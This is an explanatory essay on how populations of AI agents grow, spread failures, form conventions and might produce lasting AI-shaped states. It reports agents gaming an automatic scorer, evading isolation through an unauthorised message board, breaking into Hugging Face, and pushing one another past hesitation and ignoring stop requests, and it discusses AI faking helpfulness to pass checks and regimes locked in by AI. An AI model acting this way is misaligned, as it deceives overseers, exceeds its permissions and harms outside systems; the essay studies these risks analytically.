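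### How much the threshold depends on the assumptions

Because β is small, the exponent 1/β is large, and modest changes in the inputs move the threshold a long way.

| Change to the example | Critical size |
| --- | --- |
| None | 463 |
| β is 0.07 instead of 0.035 | 86 |
| Break-even rate is 25% instead of 20% | about 2,900 |
| 16 agents succeed 12% of the time instead of 10% | about 240 |
| 16 agents succeed 8% of the time instead of 10% | about 870 |

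The last two rows matter for measuring the threshold. A laboratory that saw a 10% success rate in 225 trials of 16 agents each would have a standard error of two percentage points. So even if it knew β and the break-even rate exactly, its estimate of the threshold could easily be wrong by a factor of two.

Nobody knows β for this task. Crawley and Tanaka found public cyber results for only 1, 4 and 16 agents. OpenAI had tested its model GPT-5.6 Sol at five levels of reasoning effort on SEC-Bench Pro, a benchmark about software vulnerabilities, and BrowseComp, a benchmark of difficult web searches. The fitted β ranged from 0.025 to 0.069 on SEC-Bench Pro and from 0.113 to 0.328 on BrowseComp. With the example's other numbers, the threshold falls from about 1,800 agents to 88 as β rises across the first range, and from 45 to 23 across the second.

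Each curve was fitted to three data points, which many other curves would also fit, and neither benchmark tests whether agents can add more agents. Crawley and Tanaka therefore treat the fits only as a check that the data don't contradict the model. The count of sixteen agents may also be wrong, because they would be a single unit by the paper's definition if one controller directed them.

Crawley and Tanaka cite a separate study by Zhan and colleagues, in which success on tasks that involve reproducing software rose with the logarithm of the number of agents, up to 1,024. This makes the general shape of the curve more believable at larger sizes, though again for a different task.

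The model also assumes that agents cooperate efficiently, and Crawley and Tanaka's appendix relaxes this assumption in several ways. If useful work grows only as N^0.72 because agents duplicate each other's searches, the threshold rises from 463 to about 1,700. This adjustment is unnecessary when β is estimated directly from success rates at different population sizes, because the data already include the duplication. If a shared channel limits how much work the group can use, the threshold might be 550, but no population would grow if β were below about 0.026. If agents in large groups interfere with each other, growth might occur only between about 760 and 2,600 agents, and only if β exceeds 0.033, which is just below the example's value of 0.035.

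The assumption that the loss rate μ is constant is harder to defend, because a larger population may be easier to detect, which would raise μ as N rises. In the example, each doubling adds only about two percentage points to the chance of success. If the break-even rate also rose by two points per doubling, the chance of success would never reach it and there would be no threshold. Scarcity also raises the break-even rate, because κ falls as agents use up the resources within reach. If scarcity begins only at large population sizes, the threshold remains and growth levels off at an upper limit, which gives the model the second attractor it lacks.

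### Pacing populations

Crawley and Tanaka base two proposals on the model. *Ecological red teaming* would extend red teaming, in which testers try to provoke dangerous behaviour, from single agents and fixed groups to population growth. In a controlled environment, testers would measure how success changes with the number of agents, how many more agents a success could support, and how quickly operators remove unauthorised ones. *Population pacing* means enlarging deployments step by step while estimating the critical size and staying below it. Developers would repeat the estimate for each new generation of models, because the critical size is lower for more capable agents.

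The case for testing larger groups doesn't depend on the number 463, only on groups being able to do what individuals can't. Developers already deploy far more agents than anyone has tested in public. In 2026, for example, OpenAI ran about 10,000 at once on a mathematical problem. An Allee effect tends to protect an island from a new species because the species usually arrives in small numbers. That protection is missing when a company starts with thousands of agents. They may also go wrong together, as when about 700 OpenAI agents joined an intrusion into Hugging Face.

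Staying below an estimated threshold is a much weaker safeguard, since the estimate could be several times too high. The model suggests that raising the break-even rate would be easier. An increase from 20% to 25%, for example by removing unauthorised agents a quarter faster, multiplies the critical size by about six. For a developer who can't measure the threshold precisely, improving detection and shutdown may be safer than relying on a carefully chosen population limit.

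### Does selection favour selfish AI?

The growth model gives every population a fixed mix of agents. Evolutionary arguments concern which kinds of agent become more common.

*Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans* (Hendrycks, 2023) applies the biologist Richard Lewontin's three conditions for natural selection to AI. Individuals must vary, later ones must resemble earlier ones, and some variants must spread faster than others. Hendrycks argues that AI development meets all three because there will be many different systems, developers build new ones from old ones, and the market favours some over others. The resemblance doesn't require exact copying. Web browsers, for example, evolved in this loose sense as rivals copied Chrome's features and Internet Explorer died out.

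Hendrycks argues that selection tends to produce selfishness, by which he means behaviour that spreads an agent's own design at others' expense, whether or not the agent intends it. Suppose one company tells its agent never to break the law, and another tells its agent only to avoid getting caught. The second agent has every option the first has and more, so it will tend to earn more, and other companies will copy it. Careful developers who build unselfish agents could therefore lose out to careless developers.

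Boudry and Friederich accept that AI may meet Lewontin's conditions but deny that selfishness follows. Dogs also meet the conditions, since they vary, inherit temperament and differ in how many puppies they leave, yet many breeds are meek and obedient because people prevented aggressive dogs from breeding. What selection favours depends on who controls reproduction and what they want. By this standard AI systems are domesticated, since people decide which ones to develop, release and withdraw. Boudry and Friederich point out that domesticated systems can still be dangerous. People also breed fighting dogs, and an army might select AI systems for lethality.

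This objection defeats the step from Lewontin's conditions to selfishness. It is weaker against the example of the two companies, in which people do the selecting and still get an agent that breaks the law. Unlike a breeder, who can see whether a dog bites, a company may not see how its agent made its profits, and Hendrycks notes that a product can spread by *appearing* useful as well as by being useful. Boudry and Friederich reply that an agent which hides its selfishness must already be selfish, and that for selfishness to build up by Darwinian selection, developers would have to fail to notice and select against many generations of slightly more selfish systems. This is a good reply about deliberate deception, but selection by an imperfect test can favour whatever passes the test, without any agent planning it.

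In Lo and Zhao's example, genuinely helping people reduces an AI type's growth by 10%, faking help by 15% and escaping human control by 20%. The people who judge AI behaviour are wrong 10% of the time, and they cut the growth of any instance they judge unhelpful. If the cut is smaller than about 12%, types that ignore people grow fastest. Between 12% and 56%, genuinely helpful types grow fastest. Above 56%, fakers grow fastest, because a cut this large does too much harm to helpful instances that are misjudged, while Lo and Zhao assume that fakers always pass.

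Boudry and Friederich agree that AI systems which copied themselves without supervision and competed for resources would be as dangerous as Hendrycks fears. They call this going feral. Müller, Steels and Szathmáry, in *Evolvable AI* (2026), draw a similar line between "breeder" scenarios, where people set the criteria and control reproduction, and "ecosystem" scenarios, where selection arises in an open environment. According to the HUN-REN Centre for Ecological Research, the three want people to have complete, centralised control over AI reproduction. They also warn that AI could pass on improvements acquired during use, which could make it evolve much faster than animals do. Boudry, in *Why AI Is Not About to Go Feral* (Quillette, 2026), welcomes their distinction but thinks the feral scenario is further away than they suggest.

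### When helping people pays

Lo and Zhao's main model, in a draft dated November 2026, describes AI systems that are between domesticated and feral. In the model, people no longer decide which systems may replicate, but the systems still need people's help after a breakdown.

The population consists of lineages, such as the copies of one model family. In each cycle of training and deployment, an instance either performs a service for people or uses all its resources to replicate itself. Lo and Zhao call performing the service aligned behaviour, and it reduces the instance's growth by a fraction c. With probability q, a shock, such as a fault in the copies' shared weights, hits the whole lineage at once. Instances then need restoring, and people prefer to restore the ones that helped them.

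Suppose first that people restore only aligned instances and that AI cannot recover alone. If a share f of the lineage is aligned, the number of instances left after a shock is proportional to f, while in a normal cycle the lineage's growth is proportional to 1 − cf. Growth compounds, so the lineage that wins in the long run has the highest average *logarithm* of growth (the same reason that a typical population of agents could shrink while the average grew). It therefore maximises

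q · ln f + (1 − q) · ln(1 − cf)

which is largest at f = q/c, or at f = 1 if q is greater than c. With a 2% chance of a shock and a 10% cost, the winning lineage is aligned 20% of the time. Helping people works like an insurance premium, and selection favours paying it without any instance caring about people or foreseeing the shock.

People make mistakes, however, and AI may recover partly on its own. Let s be the chance that people restore an aligned instance and 1 − s the chance that they restore a self-directed one. Let a be the lineage's own capacity for recovery as a fraction of what people can provide. When s is above one half, the winning share becomes

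f = q/c − (1 − q)(1 − s + a)/(2s − 1)

or zero if this is negative, and one if it is above one. For the same shock and cost, the formula gives:

| Accuracy of human help (s) | AI cannot recover alone (a = 0) | AI has a tenth of people's capacity (a = 0.1) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 100% | 20% | 10% |
| 95% | 15% | 4% |
| 90% | 8% | 0% |
| 85% | 0% | 0% |

So dependence on people isn't enough to maintain alignment. If people help almost indiscriminately, an instance gains nothing by being useful to them. Accurate help isn't enough either, because once a reaches about 0.2, no alignment remains, however accurate the help is.

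People can have more effect in normal times by also rewarding aligned instances with extra resources. If they identify those instances with 95% accuracy, a reward worth about 11% of an instance's normal growth makes up for the growth it loses by helping, and fully aligned instances outcompete the others.

Selection can also undermine these conditions. A lineage might put effort into its own recovery, and once that protects it more than helping people does, alignment in the model drops abruptly to zero. Population growth alone can have the same effect if people's capacity to help is fixed, because doubling the number of instances halves the help each one gets. People are also tempted to let others check how AI systems behave, because checking takes effort and everyone may share the benefits.

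Partial alignment may also not be enough. If aligned activity helps people exactly as much as self-directed activity harms them, and AI's influence grows without limit, the human population keeps growing only if at least half of AI activity is aligned. The best case in the table is 20%. With this shortfall, humans in the model die out when AI can outgrow them without their help. When AI can't recover from shocks alone, a shrinking human population leaves it more exposed to them, so AI numbers fall and humans never die out in the model.

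Alignment might not last once people stop enforcing it. Lo and Zhao give an example in which helping reduces an instance's reproduction by 5% per AI generation, people restore instances indiscriminately, and 50 AI generations pass in one human generation. The ratio of fully aligned to self-directed instances would fall to about 8% of its initial value within that human generation.

Lo and Zhao describe their thresholds as theoretical conditions, not forecasts, and say the quantities behind them are hard to estimate. The model's crudest simplification is to treat whether a person checks AI behaviour as an inherited trait. In reality, companies and governments would make many of these decisions and could change them within months.

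The insurance argument also holds only if the instances of a lineage choose independently, so that some will already have helped people when a shock arrives. Copies of one model with the same instructions may well act alike. If they all made the same choice in each cycle, mixing would give no protection, and selection would favour lineages that always help or never do.

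## How do behaviours and failures spread through networks of people and AI?

Many copies of an AI model can do the same thing for different reasons. One copy may have influenced the rest, or they may all have responded alike because they share a model. They may also have been pursuing the same goal, in which case even different models might have acted the same way. The cause matters because cutting the connections between systems can stop a failure from spreading but does nothing about a fault that every system already has.

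### When one failure becomes many

Suppose, with invented numbers, that each faulty AI service sends bad output to six other services, and that each of those fails as a result with probability 0.1. One failure then causes 0.6 further failures on average, those cause 0.36, and so on. The expected total, including the first, is 1/(1 − 0.6) = 2.5, which is the same formula used for a loop gain below 1.

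If a failure has a 0.2 probability of spreading to each of the six services it reaches, it causes 1.2 more failures on average. A cascade can then spread through the whole network, but this is not certain. In 26% of cases, the first failure spreads to none of the six services. If each failure always reaches six working services, about 63% of cascades die out early, counting those that never spread at all. The other 37% keep growing until they run out of services to reach. Three separate failures in a row would all die out early about a quarter of the time, so a short record of small failures is weak evidence that a network is safe.

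Real networks have hubs, which have far more connections than the rest. Suppose a failure has a 0.1 probability of spreading along each connection. If every service has six connections, a failure that arrives along one can spread along the other five, so it causes 0.5 more failures on average. Now suppose that 90% of services have four connections and 10% have 24. The average is still six, but 40% of connections lead to a hub. A spreading failure therefore reaches a service with 0.4 × 23 + 0.6 × 3 = 11 onward connections on average and causes 1.1 more failures. The hubs have raised this number above one, which makes a system-wide cascade possible.

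Clustering, where a service's neighbours are also connected to each other, usually slows failures that spread from one service to the next. If a failing service has six working neighbours and each has a 0.2 probability of failing as a result, it causes 1.2 more failures on average. If two of the six have already failed, it causes only 0.8. Clustering may instead help a new tool spread among people who adopt it only after several colleagues have, because people in a tight cluster reinforce each other's habits.

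People and software also adapt during a cascade. Operators who start checking a faulty service's output might cut the probability from 0.2 to 0.1, which would end the cascade. But customers who leave a failed service may overload its competitors and spread the failure further.

A failure can also pass between different kinds of network. Kolt and colleagues give the example of AI systems that control the water supply for cooling data centres, which run other AI systems. They expect AI systems with few outside connections to pose less severe risks.

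### Why shared models fail together

Suppose 100 services never exchange anything and each fails on 1% of days. If their faults are unrelated, ten or more will fail on the same day less than once in ten million days. If they all run on one model and fail only when it does, all 100 will fail together three or four times a year. Both cases average one failure a day, so average failure rates can't reveal a monoculture.

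Shared errors also make it less useful to ask several models and take the majority answer. In another invented example, three models each get 10% of yes-or-no questions wrong.

| How the models' errors overlap | Majority is wrong |
| --- | --- |
| Errors are unrelated | 2.8% |
| Half of each model's errors are common to all three | 5.8% |
| All errors are common to all three | 10% |

Buying the models from three companies doesn't guarantee the first row, because developers train on much of the same public text.

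Kolt and colleagues give several reasons to expect failures to overlap. Many products are built on a few foundation models, so a small defect in one model can appear in all of its products. An attack that works on one model may also work on others with a similar architecture. Even failures on unrelated tasks can occur together, since models that produce insecure code also tend to give malicious advice. These are good reasons, but they don't show how large the correlation is, and its size accounts for the difference between 2.8% and 10% in the table. Sharing a model also has advantages, since many products can reuse one expensive model and a single repair can reach all of them.

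### How groups of models settle on a convention

Conventions are a useful test case because the options are equally good, so merit can't explain which one wins. In *Emergent Social Conventions and Collective Bias in LLM Populations* (2024), Flint Ashery, Aiello and Baronchelli had 24 copies of a language model play a naming game. In each turn, a program picked two copies at random, and each chose a name from a list of ten letters. Both gained 100 points if the names matched and lost 50 if they didn't. Each copy saw only its own last five interactions, and the prompt didn't mention a group. The program shuffled the list every time so that no letter could benefit from its position.

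The groups settled on a single letter with all four models tested, within about 15 rounds for three of the models. Larger groups, of up to 200 copies, also agreed. The points gave every pair a reason to match but didn't favour any letter.

To find out what did, the team reduced the list to two letters. Copies with no history chose them about equally often, yet groups usually settled on the same one. The table shows how often they did so, and how many *committed* agents (agents that always used the other letter) it took to overturn each convention once a group had settled on it.

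| Model | Runs won by the stronger letter | Agents needed to overturn the stronger letter | Agents needed to overturn the weaker letter |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Llama 3 70B | 40 of 40 | 6 of 48 | 1 of 48 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 40 of 40 | 10 of 24 | 0 of 24 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 26 of 40 | 5 of 24 | 5 of 24 |
| Llama 2 70B | 36 of 40 | 16 of 24 | 11 of 24 |

Flint Ashery and colleagues conclude that a group can develop a bias that its members don't have individually. For Claude, the evidence of a group bias is uncertain, since a fair coin would give a split at least as uneven as its 26 to 14 about 8% of the time. For the Llama models, the group bias is clear, but the individual copies were neutral only while their memories were empty. After playing M against Q and then Q against M, a copy of Llama 3.1 chose M 84.8% of the time. With the letters swapped, it chose Q only 45.1% of the time.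 A neutral player would choose M in the first case as often as Q in the second.

So a single copy does have the bias, and a tester could find it by giving that copy a history. The group matters because it determines which histories occur and how often. The result is partly an effect of monoculture, since all 24 copies respond to the same history in the same lopsided way.

Tanaka (2026), in *When Is Collective Intelligence a Lottery?*, asks when such a bias decides the winner and when luck does. In Tanaka's model, each agent holds a probability for every name. A speaker draws a name at random from its own probabilities, and the listener moves a fraction α of the way towards it:

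new belief = (1 − α) · old belief + α · name heard

If agents sent each other their full probabilities, a group that began completely undecided would stay undecided. Instead, each agent sends only a name drawn at random from its probabilities, and the listener treats that name as evidence and becomes more likely to repeat it. Tanaka calls this *memetic drift*, after genetic drift in biology. In model collapse, chance removes rare words in much the same way.

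In a larger group, each draw has less effect on the whole, so luck matters less and a small bias matters more. Suppose a bias multiplies the odds of saying name A by e^h, and each message contains m names. In a group of N agents that starts undecided between two names, the chance that A wins is approximately

1/(1 + e^(−mNh/α))

In an invented example, an undecided speaker says A 50.5% of the time (h = 0.02), each message contains one name, and α = 0.5.

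| Agents | Chance that A wins |
| --- | --- |
| 8 | 58% |
| 25 | 73% |
| 100 | 98% |
| 800 | almost 100% |

In Tanaka's experiment, groups of GPT-4o agents had to call something "Dog" or "Cat". The winning name varied from run to run in groups of eight, but "Cat" won consistently in groups of 800. The agents got no reward for agreeing, so a convention can form without a shared objective.

In further tests with GPT-4o and Claude Haiku 4.5, the number of interactions needed to reach agreement grew roughly with the square of the group's size, as the model predicts. These counts include only runs that ended in agreement, so they may understate how long agreement takes.

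A company that tests eight agents could therefore miss a bias that would decide nearly every outcome among 800. Agreement in a small group also doesn't show that the agents reasoned their way to the answer. Running the group again is a simple check, because a different answer may win if the first result was due to luck.

### What the network changes

In both of these experiments, any agent could meet any other. *Network topology shapes consensus and vulnerability in LLM populations* (Passaro, Flint and colleagues, 2026) compares that arrangement with fixed networks of 1,000 to 100,000 agents. Running a language model for every turn would have taken too much computation, so the agents followed tables that an earlier study had extracted from GPT-4o, Llama 3.1 70B, QwQ-32B and Phi-4. The tables give the probability of each word for every possible state of an agent's memory. The agents chose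 between two words, such as "she" and "he", and the team tested eleven pairs.

Which word won usually depended more on the model than on the network. In 42 of the 44 combinations of model and word pair, the agents agreed on a word in every run. In 40 of those 42, the same word won most runs on every network. The other two both involved GPT-4o. In one of them, with 10,000 agents, "she" won every run when any agent could meet any other, but "he" won 95% of runs when each agent had four fixed partners.

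Agreement usually took longer when each agent had only a few fixed partners, up to 12 times as long for QwQ, although it was faster for some of Llama's word pairs. Local agreements that conflict with the rest of the population can persist in small neighbourhoods.

In one experiment, Llama agents never agreed on "young" or "old" when anyone could meet anyone, but always did when each had four fixed partners. When each agent still had four partners but these were reshuffled before every interaction, the agents never agreed. The model and task were the same throughout, so the difference here came from the network, specifically from lasting contact between neighbours.

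People may respond to networks differently from simulated agents. Passaro and colleagues cite an experiment in which people reached a shared convention when they mixed freely, but not on random networks where each person had four neighbours. The simulated agents did reach agreement on such networks, perhaps partly because they had up to 100,000 rounds to do so.

### How a few agents can overturn a convention

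Adding committed agents can test whether a settled convention is an attractor. In the naming game, the result depended heavily on the model and the letter. The stronger letter had the larger basin of attraction. Llama 3.1's weaker letter was not an attractor, because a group that started in full agreement on it switched even without committed agents.

The groups that succeeded ranged from 2% of the population to 67%, which is a majority. An experiment with people found a threshold of 25%. The percentages for different models are only roughly comparable, because Flint Ashery and colleagues gave Llama 3 a shorter memory and a larger group, and ran it only three times per condition.

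Passaro and colleagues found that the committed agents' position in the network also matters. Their network had 10,000 agents, most with only a few partners and a few hubs with up to 100. The second column of the table gives their median result across all models and word pairs. The last column gives the estimated share of the conversation those agents account for, based on how many connections agents in each position have.

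| Position of the committed agents | Share of agents needed | Their share of all turns |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Hubs | 2.6% | about 16% |
| Random | 16.0% | about 16% |
| Agents with the fewest connections | 34.9% | about 17% |

The last column is nearly constant because the program picks a connection at random for each conversation, so an agent with 100 connections speaks 25 times as often as one with four. The same estimate for a network with few hubs gives about 13% for all three positions. So hubs seem to be powerful here because they talk more, not because of their position in the network. If that holds on real platforms, limiting how often any one agent can post would make hubs less attractive to an attacker. Such an attacker would only need to place stubborn but otherwise ordinary agents where they are heard most, without hacking anything.

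The thresholds behind these medians vary widely between models. With randomly placed agents on the network with hubs, the median threshold was 0.1% for words that Llama tends to abandon and 37.1% for words that QwQ prefers.

A group can also look more robust than it is when tests let any agent meet any other. Overturning Phi-4's preferred words took 28.8% of agents in such a group, but only 12.8% when each agent had four fixed partners. Llama's preferred words were again an exception, as the threshold rose from 23.7% to 30.7%.

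Real populations of agents probably have hubs too. Passaro and colleagues cite studies of Moltbook, a social platform for AI agents, where hundreds of thousands of agents form communities with a very hierarchical structure. That makes the hub results relevant, but the structure alone doesn't show who influenced whom. Two agents may post similar things because they run on the same model or because their owners gave them similar instructions. Researchers would need to know which posts people had prompted before concluding that the agents had developed a convention of their own.

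### The Hugging Face incident

In July 2026, OpenAI agents taking a cybersecurity test broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. The independent account is the AI evaluator METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), written by two of its staff and a researcher from Redwood Research. Starting on 8 July, OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents and meant them to work in isolation. One agent stuck on its task left a request for help where others could find it, and this became an unauthorised message board.

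Within a few hours, more than 50 agents had joined the board and sent over a thousand messages. By 13 July, about 1,200 agents had exchanged over 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 of them had taken part in the attack. Crawley and Tanaka count agents that join in this way as population growth, although they were already running before they joined.

The numbers don't give a simple rate of spread, because OpenAI launched more batches of agents on 10 and 11 July. A message board can also expose far more agents to each message than a network in which each failure reaches six neighbours. If 1,200 agents read a message and each has only a 0.1% chance of acting on it and posting a similar one, each message still leads to 1.2 more on average.

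A shared objective seems to explain much of who joined. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) reports that its models had never solved 198 of the test's 898 tasks. Those tasks were 22% of the test but 93% of the tasks discussed on the board. According to METR, the agents that looked for ways to cheat usually had tasks that were unintentionally impossible. They were all trying to find a general way to trick the automatic scorer, so a discovery by one agent could help the others. METR thinks they attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the scorer worked.

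The agents also shared a false belief that the scorer would check how they had found their answers. Most had already obtained the answer to their task by cheating, but this belief kept them working for days. The extra work didn't improve their scores because OpenAI's version of the test made no such check. Some agents had read about the check in the test's published paper, and agents also repeated the claim to each other on the board. Nobody can say how much of the agreement came from the board without knowing what each agent read first.

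Agents running one internal OpenAI model accounted for most of the activity, though agents running GPT-5.6 Sol also took part. OpenAI found that unauthorised communication between agents had become more common during a training run that contributed to the internal model. It believes this behaviour grew out of training on tasks where agents were allowed to work together. But the 1,200 agents that took part were at most about 6% of those launched, so sharing a model was probably not enough on its own to make an agent join.

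The message board let the agents do things that none of them could have done alone. Some risked their own tasks by running experiments to gather information for the rest. One agent became a hub, and METR estimates that it sent about 10% of all work assignments while it was active. Of 30 agents METR randomly sampled, nine had received work that could be traced to it.

Agents also adopted goals from one another. In one case, an agent recognised that it shouldn't do unauthorised harm to a real system and paused. Another agent then wrote "GO" and set a six-minute deadline. But some agents worked against each other, blocking others' work and ignoring requests to stop.

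The board was partly a product of the model and the task. Agents had built an earlier board during training. OpenAI erased it in early July while rebuilding the affected software, without realising how important it was, and by 8 July agents had made another. This wasn't a controlled experiment, but it suggests that removing a channel may not help for long if the same agents still have a reason to communicate and a way to do it.

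METR analysed only agents that used the board, so it did not compare them with similar agents that never found it. Its staff also had to leave much of the reading to AI agents, which they describe as often unreliable. The counts of agents and messages are therefore more reliable than any estimate of how much the board changed what an individual agent did.

OpenAI has responded by isolating its agents more strictly, which addresses the channel, and by setting stricter alignment requirements, which address the model. It could also address the shared objective by removing impossible tasks from the test or by letting an agent report that its task can't be solved.

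## Could society settle into a lasting state shaped by AI?

Enough committed agents can overturn a convention among AI agents, and an experimenter can always add more of them. But some philosophers and AI researchers worry that society could enter a state that nobody could overturn, perhaps for millions of years. In some accounts, a government or an AI system deliberately takes control, while in others people gradually lose influence without anyone intending it.

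### Persistent states

*The case for strong longtermism* (Greaves and MacAskill, 2021) argues that the most important feature of people's actions today is their effect on the far future. An obvious objection, which Greaves and MacAskill call the washing-out hypothesis, is that predictable effects fade over time. For example, nobody may be able to say how a government's choice between two policies now will change the world in a thousand years. They accept the hypothesis for some decisions, but think it fails when a decision affects which of several *persistent states* the world ends up in.

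A persistent state is a set of conditions that, once the world enters it, is expected to last an extremely long time. For the argument to work, at least two such states must differ greatly in value. The world must not be in either yet but must have some chance of settling into one in the foreseeable future, and people must be able to change how likely each one is by acting now.

In an earlier draft, Greaves and MacAskill used the term "attractor states". The newer term is more accurate, because their definition doesn't require the world to approach the state from many starting points or return to it after a disturbance. Human extinction is their clearest example, and it lasts because humans are very unlikely to evolve again. An attractor, by contrast, may not last long. The office that delegated nothing to AI was at an attractor, but a new manager who ordered staff to delegate half of all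 decisions would push it past the 40% tipping point in a day.

Because persistence is judged by expected duration, a regime can count as persistent even if it will almost certainly collapse soon. Suppose a regime has a 1% chance of lasting a billion years and otherwise collapses within a year. Its expected duration is about ten million years.

### The arithmetic of persistence

Greaves and MacAskill estimate that $1 billion of carefully chosen spending could lower the risk of an AI catastrophe this century by at least 0.001 percentage points. They admit that no hard quantitative evidence supports such figures. Assuming 10²⁴ expected future lives, they value every $100 of that spending as much as saving a trillion lives. This calculation treats the catastrophe as at least as bad as extinction, so preventing a bad state that people could escape after 10,000 years would count for far less.

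How long a state lasts depends on the yearly chance, r, that something ends it. If r is constant, the state survives T years with probability

e^(−rT)

which is almost the same as (1 − r)^T when r is small.

| Yearly chance of ending (r) | Survives 100 years | Survives 10,000 years | Survives 1 million years |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.01 | 37% | almost 0 | almost 0 |
| 0.001 | 90% | 0.005% | almost 0 |
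| 0.0001 | 99% | 37% | almost 0 |
| 0.000001 | 99.99% | 99% | 37% |

Over a century, an annual risk of collapse of one in a thousand looks fairly similar to one in a million. Over 10,000 years, a society would almost certainly collapse at the higher risk and survive at the lower one.

In *The Epistemic Challenge to Longtermism*, Tarsney (2019) uses this formula to examine an objection he calls "Weak Attractors". The objection is that people may be able to improve the world's state a hundred years from now, but that this may hardly change its state a million years from now. In a later version of the paper, Tarsney compares two ways of spending $1 million. Public health programmes would yield 10,000 years of healthy life, while work against existential risks would, he assumes, raise humanity's chance of surviving the next thousand years by 2 × 10⁻¹⁴.

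In this comparison, r covers two kinds of event that would stop the original spending from making a difference. A later catastrophe could destroy the civilisation that the money had saved, or, if humanity had died out, another intelligent species might have evolved and taken its place. Similarly, a political reform matters less if people would soon have introduced it anyway.

If humanity stays on Earth and enjoys 6 billion years of healthy life per calendar year, the spending adds 2 × 10⁻¹⁴ × 6 × 10⁹ = 0.00012 expected years of healthy life in the first year of the far future. The yearly benefit then shrinks as e^(−rT), so the total over time is about 0.00012/r. This total exceeds 10,000 only if r is below 0.000000012, which means such events happen less than about once every 83 million years on average.

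If humanity settles other stars, the threshold is much easier to meet. The reachable volume of space grows with the cube of time, so long survival is worth far more. r then only needs to be below 0.000135, or one event in about 7,400 years. Within part of the range, cutting r to a tenth makes the spending 10,000 times as valuable.

Tarsney chose most of his other inputs to be unfavourable to longtermism. If the same money lowered the risk by one in ten billion and life on Earth became a hundred times as valuable, the Earth-only threshold would rise to 0.006. But he finds r the hardest quantity to estimate. He is fairly confident that it is below 0.01 and sees no clear reason to rule out 10⁻²⁰.

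Nobody has measured r for any society over such periods. Historical records can't narrow it down much, and there are none for governments run by AI. A constitution that has lasted 200 years could still face a 1.5% yearly risk of collapse, because at that risk it would have a 5% chance of lasting that long. By the same standard, showing that r is below one in a million would take three million years of records without a collapse, such as 200 years from each of 15,000 similar, independent institutions.

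Averaging the plausible values of r doesn't solve the problem either. If r is equally likely to be 0.001 or 0.000001, the chance of surviving 10,000 years is about 49.5%, whereas using the average of the two values would give 0.7%. Small values of r largely determine the chance of long-run survival, even for someone who thinks them unlikely. Tarsney shows that a one-in-a-thousand chance of settling the stars, combined with a one-in-a-thousand chance that r is then one in a million or less, is enough to make the longtermist option about 47 times as valuable as public health. He is uncomfortable with this conclusion because it rests on tiny probabilities of enormous benefits.

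The epistemic challenge is compatible with lock-in. Some institutions or values may well become very hard to change after a certain point, but Tarsney worries that people understand societies too poorly to tell which ones while they can still influence them.

### Why AI might make a regime last

To claim that AI could make a regime permanent is, in effect, to claim that it could make r very small. Greaves and MacAskill describe an authoritarian country that develops superintelligent AI first and uses it to dominate the world. Dictatorships have ended when their leaders died, when soldiers staged coups or when citizens rebelled. In this scenario, AI police prevent rebellion and an AI army removes the danger of a coup. Before dying, the leader hands power to an AI system with the same goals, which can copy itself indefinitely. In another scenario, a misaligned AI system takes power for itself.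 Greaves and MacAskill think either kind of rule could last as long as civilisation does.

They rely here on a manuscript by the physicist Jess Riedel, who later wrote *AGI and Lock-in* (2022) with Lukas Finnveden and Carl Shulman. The three argue that, with sufficiently general AI, digital storage with error correction could preserve a detailed statement of values without the drift that affects human traditions. AI-run institutions could then pursue those values competently for millions, and perhaps trillions, of years. The three do not predict that anyone will do this.

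Holden Karnofsky's "most important century" essays also rely on lock-in, which he had earlier listed among their weakest points. In *Weak point in “most important century”*, he calls his treatment of it "pretty hand-wavy".

The argument shows that several familiar causes of political change could disappear, but it can't show that r would be one in a million rather than one in a thousand, because r also depends on causes nobody has thought of. A single flaw shared by all the copies could also bring down the whole regime. If several AI-run powers remained, one could overthrow another, so the strongest versions of the argument require a single power with no serious rivals.

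### Gradual disempowerment

A lasting state may not require anyone to seize power. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) gives two reasons why economies, states and cultures serve people, however imperfectly. People steer them deliberately, for example by voting, striking or boycotting a company. These systems also need people's work and thought to function, so one that fails to meet basic human needs eventually collapses. Kulveit and colleagues think this second source of influence is easy to overlook because no society has ever been without it.

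They use the economy as their most detailed example. In the United States, consumer spending makes up about 70% of GDP, and pay for labour has stayed at around 60% for over a century. Coffee is easy to buy because customers have money, and most of them have money because someone pays for their work. The argument can be set out as a causal chain:

1. Companies replace workers with AI and give it more decisions, because competitors that do so become faster and cheaper.
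2. Wages make up a smaller share of income, so households account for a smaller share of spending.
3. Companies have less reason to make what people want and more reason to serve AI-run businesses.
4. Governments get more of their revenue from taxes on AI profits than from taxes on wages, so they have less reason to represent citizens.
5. AI replaces people in art and companionship, and governments use it to influence what citizens think, which makes it harder for people to organise.
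6. Companies that profit from AI use their wealth to influence laws and public opinion in favour of replacing more workers.

The last step leads back to the first, so the chain is a reinforcing loop. Expectations can create another loop before AI is good enough to do the work. If young people expect AI to take over translation, for example, fewer will train as translators, which gives companies more reason to buy AI.

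Kulveit and colleagues distinguish two outcomes. In *relative disempowerment*, people may grow richer while losing influence over the economy. In an invented example, an economy grows from 100 to 1,000 units while households' share of spending falls from 70% to 10%. Household spending rises from 70 to 100 units, but companies now get 90% of their sales from other buyers. In *absolute disempowerment*, people struggle to meet basic needs, perhaps because AI-run businesses outbid them for land and energy.

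Like Lo and Zhao's population model, Kulveit and colleagues' argument makes AI's usefulness to people depend on how much it relies on them, but it covers whole institutions and uses no equations. Each link in the chain is plausible, and economists can measure the first two. It remains unclear whether the loop's gain is above 1, or whether laws and elections would limit it.

### Related accounts of slow catastrophe

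Andrew Critch's *What Multipolar Failure Looks Like* (2021) also describes a catastrophe in which no single AI system takes over. In one of his stories, companies automate their management and increasingly trade with one another. Together they use up things that people need and machines don't, such as drinking water and farmland. Critch emphasises that the process doesn't depend on any particular company, because if one refuses to take part, another takes its place. Kulveit and colleagues also think competition works this way, but they pay more attention to why voters and governments might fail to intervene.

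Atoosa Kasirzadeh's account of *accumulative risk* puts more weight on shocks. *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025) describes this kind of risk as a series of less severe disruptions that weaken society's resilience until a critical event triggers a catastrophe. In an invented example, a society can survive any shock smaller than size 10, and shocks of size k or larger come once every 2^k years on average, so a fatal shock comes about once every 1,024 years. Five disruptions, such as a series of cyberattacks or a loss of trust in the news, then each lower that limit by one. A fatal shock now comes about once every 32 years, although none of the five disruptions did much visible damage.

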